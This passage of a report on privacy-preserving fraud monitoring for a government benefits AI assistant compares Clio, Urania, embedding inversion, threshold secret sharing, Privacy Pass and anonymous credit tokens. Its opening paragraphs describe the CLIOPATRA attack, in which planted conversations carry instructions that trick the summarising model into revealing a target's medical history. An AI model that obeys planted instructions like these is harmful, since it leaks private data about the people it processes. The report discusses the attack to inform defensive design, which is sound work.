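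*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) argues that this audit left out a serious attack. Suppose an attacker knows a man's age, sex and one of his symptoms and wants to learn his illness. The attacker plants conversations that resemble his, one fewer than the minimum group size, so that Clio keeps the group only if his conversation joins it. The planted conversations also contain instructions that trick the model into putting his illness in the group's description. On a local copy of Clio with invented medical conversations, the attack revealed the medical history in up to 65% of cases, and the answers were almost always right.

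Anthropic replies that such an attack is possible but impractical, because it studies a random sample of conversations and publishes the dates only afterwards, so an attacker can't be sure that the planted ones will be included. That is a reasonable defence of its research programme, but it wouldn't apply to a benefits assistant whose monitor continuously processed every conversation. The attacker would still have to see the group descriptions, which the agency presumably wouldn't publish, so the main danger would come from staff and contractors.

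### A mathematical guarantee for groups

Google's researchers have built a similar system with a formal limit on what its results can reveal. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, use differential privacy, which adds random noise so that any one conversation has little effect on the output. If $D$ and $D'$ are two sets of conversations that differ by one, and $M$ is the system, the basic version of the guarantee is that for every set of possible results $S$,

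$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives more privacy. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, adding one conversation can make any result at most about 1.1 times as likely. Adding forty can make it up to about 55 times as likely ($e^{4}$). The results could therefore show that a ring exists while hiding whether any one person asked a question.

But they couldn't name the ring's members, because a result that pointed to one account would break the guarantee. The agency would have to look for them another way, such as by examining the claims. If the guarantee covers each conversation separately, a claimant with ten conversations gets only a tenth of the protection, measured by $\varepsilon$, of a claimant with one. The agency should therefore apply the guarantee to each person, but to do that it has to know which conversations came from the same person.

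The noise doesn't seem to ruin the results. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (2026) describes how Google used Urania to study image-generation prompts and reports that evaluators had preferred some of its summaries to ones made without the privacy protection. Urania looks like a better starting point than Clio for spotting general trends in how people use a government assistant.

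### Why stored embeddings are not anonymous

Clio, the online stateful monitor and TwinGate all turn text into numbers called embeddings. An attacker can often turn these back into words, so an agency could mislead people by saying that it deletes their questions and keeps "only numbers".

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tested whether text can be recovered from its embedding. They used short texts of 60 to 80 characters, about as long as "Can I still claim housing benefit if my husband moves back in?" They trained one model to guess a text from its embedding and a second to compare the guess's embedding with the original embedding and correct the wording, up to five times. Training both models for OpenAI's embeddings took less than three days on five graphics processors.

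| Source of the embedding | Health-related prompts recovered exactly | General prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 47.4% | 24.5% |
| Mistral's mistral-embed | 31.6% | 18.5% |
| GTR-base, an older open model | 14.8% | 11.1% |

A guess counted as exactly right even if its capital letters or surrounding spaces differed from the original. Many of the other guesses were close in meaning, which may be enough for a snooper. Elaasar and Lopes suggest that health questions may have been easier because they use stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of", and questions about benefits also use many stock phrases. Long conversations would probably be harder to recover word for word, but an agency should still protect stored embeddings as carefully as the text.

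### Revealing identities only past a threshold

Another approach hides a person's identity until enough suspicious sessions accumulate. It uses secret sharing, which splits a secret into pieces so that a chosen number of them reveal it and fewer reveal nothing.

Suppose the secret is 42 and the threshold is three. The sign-in service picks a random curve that equals 42 at zero, such as

$$f(x) = 42 + 5x + 2x^2$$

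The shares are points on the curve: $f(1) = 49$, $f(2) = 60$, $f(3) = 75$, and so on. Three points fix a curve of this kind, and anyone who has the first three can work out that

$$f(0) = 3 \times 49 - 3 \times 60 + 75 = 42$$

Someone with only the first two shares knows that the secret is the third share minus 33, but can't work it out because the third share could be anything. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, so even the size of a share reveals nothing about the secret.

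The sign-in service for a benefits assistant could encrypt each claimant's name and split the decryption key into shares, any three of which would recover it. It would attach a different share to every session, along with a code showing which shares belong together. The assistant would keep the share if a filter flagged the session and discard it otherwise. Once three of a claimant's sessions had been flagged, staff could combine the shares and decrypt the name.

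In August 2021, Apple announced a similar plan for photographs. iPhones would check pictures being uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service, against a list of known child abuse images. The phone would compute a code for each picture that stayed the same if someone resized it, and upload the code in encrypted form. Each match would give Apple one share of a key. At about 30 matches, Apple could decrypt low-resolution copies of the matching pictures, and staff would review them before reporting anyone. Apple estimated the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year.

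Privacy groups and security researchers objected that the system could search for anything on the list, so a government might demand that Apple add political images. Apple promised to refuse such demands and to use only entries supplied by child-safety organisations in at least two jurisdictions. Within two weeks, researchers made unrelated pictures that produced the same code. Apple postponed the plan that September and dropped it in December 2022. It later explained that scanning for one kind of content would make bulk surveillance possible.

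One objection was that Apple would be searching people's own phones. That wouldn't apply to a government assistant, because people send it their questions. But the objection about the list would be stronger. Critics feared that a government might put pressure on Apple, and here the government would write the list itself.

The cryptography would also protect conversations less well than photographs. Apple's system checked whether a photograph matched a known image, and Apple couldn't use the shares from photographs that didn't match. There is no list of known fraudulent questions, so a model has to read and judge every session. The assistant also receives a usable share from each session, so a dishonest operator could keep three from ordinary sessions.

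A high threshold protects people from random errors, but much less from errors that share a cause. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 1% of an honest person's sessions, and she has 50 sessions in a year. If the errors are unrelated, a threshold of three flags gives about a 1.4% chance of exposing her, or 14,000 people in a million. A threshold of ten lowers the chance to about seven in 100 billion. But if a messy separation makes the filter flag 20% of her sessions, she has a 56% chance of reaching ten. Apple's figure of one in a trillion was an average over all accounts, so it is a poor guide for the claimants most at risk.

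### Limiting users without identifying them

An agency can also limit how much each person uses a service without learning who is using it. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains the basic method, called Privacy Pass. Cloudflare is a company that protects websites from attacks. Adapted to a government assistant, the method would work like this:

1. A claimant signs in, and her device creates a random number and disguises it.
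2. The sign-in service signs the disguised number without being able to read it.
3. Her device removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the original number. The number and signature together are a token.
4. When she asks a question, her device sends a token. The assistant checks the signature and makes sure that nobody has used the number before.

The sign-in service has a record that a citizen received, say, ten tokens for the day, but it can't recognise them when she uses them. Her device should collect them in advance, because a token issued at 10:00 and used a second later is easy to trace to her.

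Computing time isn't much of an obstacle. In Cloudflare's tests, a server took 2.7 milliseconds to sign a token, so one processor core could sign a day's supply for a million people, at ten tokens each, in about seven and a half hours. Checking a token is far quicker. Privacy Pass is also widely used. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), a secondary summary, Cloudflare has run it since 2019 and handles billions of tokens a day.

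The method limits volume, though, so it does little against a slow campaign. Cloudflare notes that a website can't revoke a token once it is issued. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (2026), a draft standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), warns more broadly that abuse controls don't work with anonymous sign-in if they depend on knowing who the abuser is.

A newer scheme called Anonymous Credit Tokens partly solves this by keeping a running balance on the user's device. The device proves that it has enough credit without showing how much. The server then deducts credits for the request and returns a fresh token that nobody can link to the old one. An agency might give everyone 100 credits a quarter and deduct one for an ordinary question and ten for a question that a filter flags as odd. Ten odd questions would use up the balance, even if the person asked them weeks apart, and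 the agency would hold no record connecting them.

Of these designs, this one comes closest to account-level detection without an account history. But the claimant with the messy separation would run out of credits too, and no official could find out why unless she came forward. A ring with forty stolen identities would get forty credit balances. The scheme is also new. Schlesinger's *Anonymous Credit Tokens Privacy Pass Integration* says that Cloudflare and Google are exploring it as a way to limit AI agents.

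Other schemes let a service block someone it can't identify. In Nymble, a person receives a series of tickets that can't be linked to each other. If the service complains about one, an outside authority lets the service recognise that person's later tickets for a limited time, but the earlier ones stay unlinkable. Akama, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2026) point out in *STAR* that if the authorities and the service collude, they can identify everyone. With a government assistant, the authorities and the service might all be government bodies.

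Akama and colleagues' own system limits requests without relying on the authorities to stay separate from each other. It checks requests inside a part of the server's processor that the operator can't see into, and it handles about 13,900 requests a second on one core. People have to trust the hardware, and the design assumes that each person can register only once and that something else hides their network address.

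Anonymity also has to last. Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials would have let a device make many unlinkable tokens from a single sign-in. But an IETF (2026) presentation explains how someone with a quantum computer could work out which tokens came from the same credential. A government that had used this scheme and kept its logs could have linked today's questions decades later. The working group stopped developing the scheme on 22 July 2026 because it couldn't find an attractive version without this weakness, according to the document history of Hernandez, Yun and Wood (2026), *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials*.

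### Who holds the keys

Most of these designs fail if one organisation has the detector's results, the codes and the key that links the codes to people. An agency could split the key using the same secret sharing, so that the agency, the data protection authority and a court each hold one share and any two shares can rebuild it. Fraud staff who wanted a name would then have to persuade the data protection authority or the court to provide its share.

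Technology can enforce some limits on how agencies use citizens' data. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025), in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*, describe a Google system in which sealed processors can decrypt people's data only to run processing steps approved in advance. Google Research's *Toward provably private insights into AI use* adds that outsiders can inspect what the system does. A benefits agency could publish its approved steps, so that the public could see if it added a search for expired visas. A government could still change the law and approve such a search, but it would be harder to do quietly.

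Independent approval works only if the number of requests is manageable. If a reviewer spent 15 minutes on each of the roughly 36,000 innocent people whom Magnet would flag in the earlier example, the work would take 9,000 hours, and the reviewer would probably start approving requests without reading them. The agency should send the reviewer only cases that have passed a second check, and publish how many requests the reviewer refuses. A refusal rate near zero would suggest either that staff choose cases very carefully or that the reviewer approves them without scrutiny.

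Deletion should be automatic and include backups, or the agency could restore an old key. The agency should still keep evidence that people may need for an appeal. It should also publish how many people it flagged and identified, and how many of them had done nothing wrong, with separate figures for groups such as disabled people and those who write in other languages. It would need to collect some sensitive data to produce those figures, but without them nobody outside the agency could tell whether the monitoring was justified.

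| Design | What the agency keeps | Who can identify a person | Which slow campaigns it can catch | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited access and checks on claims | Claim records and counts of files opened | The agency, from the claim or login | Record probing and false claims | Stolen logins, good forgeries |
| Bits under a changing code | A few bytes per account until the code changes | Whoever holds the key and the account list | Those that gather enough components under one code | Slower campaigns, several accounts, attacks not on the list |
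| Groups with minimum sizes or added noise | Group descriptions, plus the conversations or embeddings used to make them | Nobody from the descriptions, if the protections hold; anyone who can read the stored conversations may be able to | Large rings, without naming their members | Lone schemers, small rings, planted conversations |
| Identity revealed past a threshold | Encrypted names, codes and shares from flagged sessions | Anyone with enough shares | Those in which enough single sessions look suspicious | Harmless-looking sessions, honest people with unusual lives, an operator who keeps extra shares |
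| Anonymous tokens and credits | Used token numbers | Nobody from the tokens alone, though the text or network address may give a person away | Repeated odd questions under one credential, if the tokens carry a balance | Many stolen identities, honest people who run out of credit |
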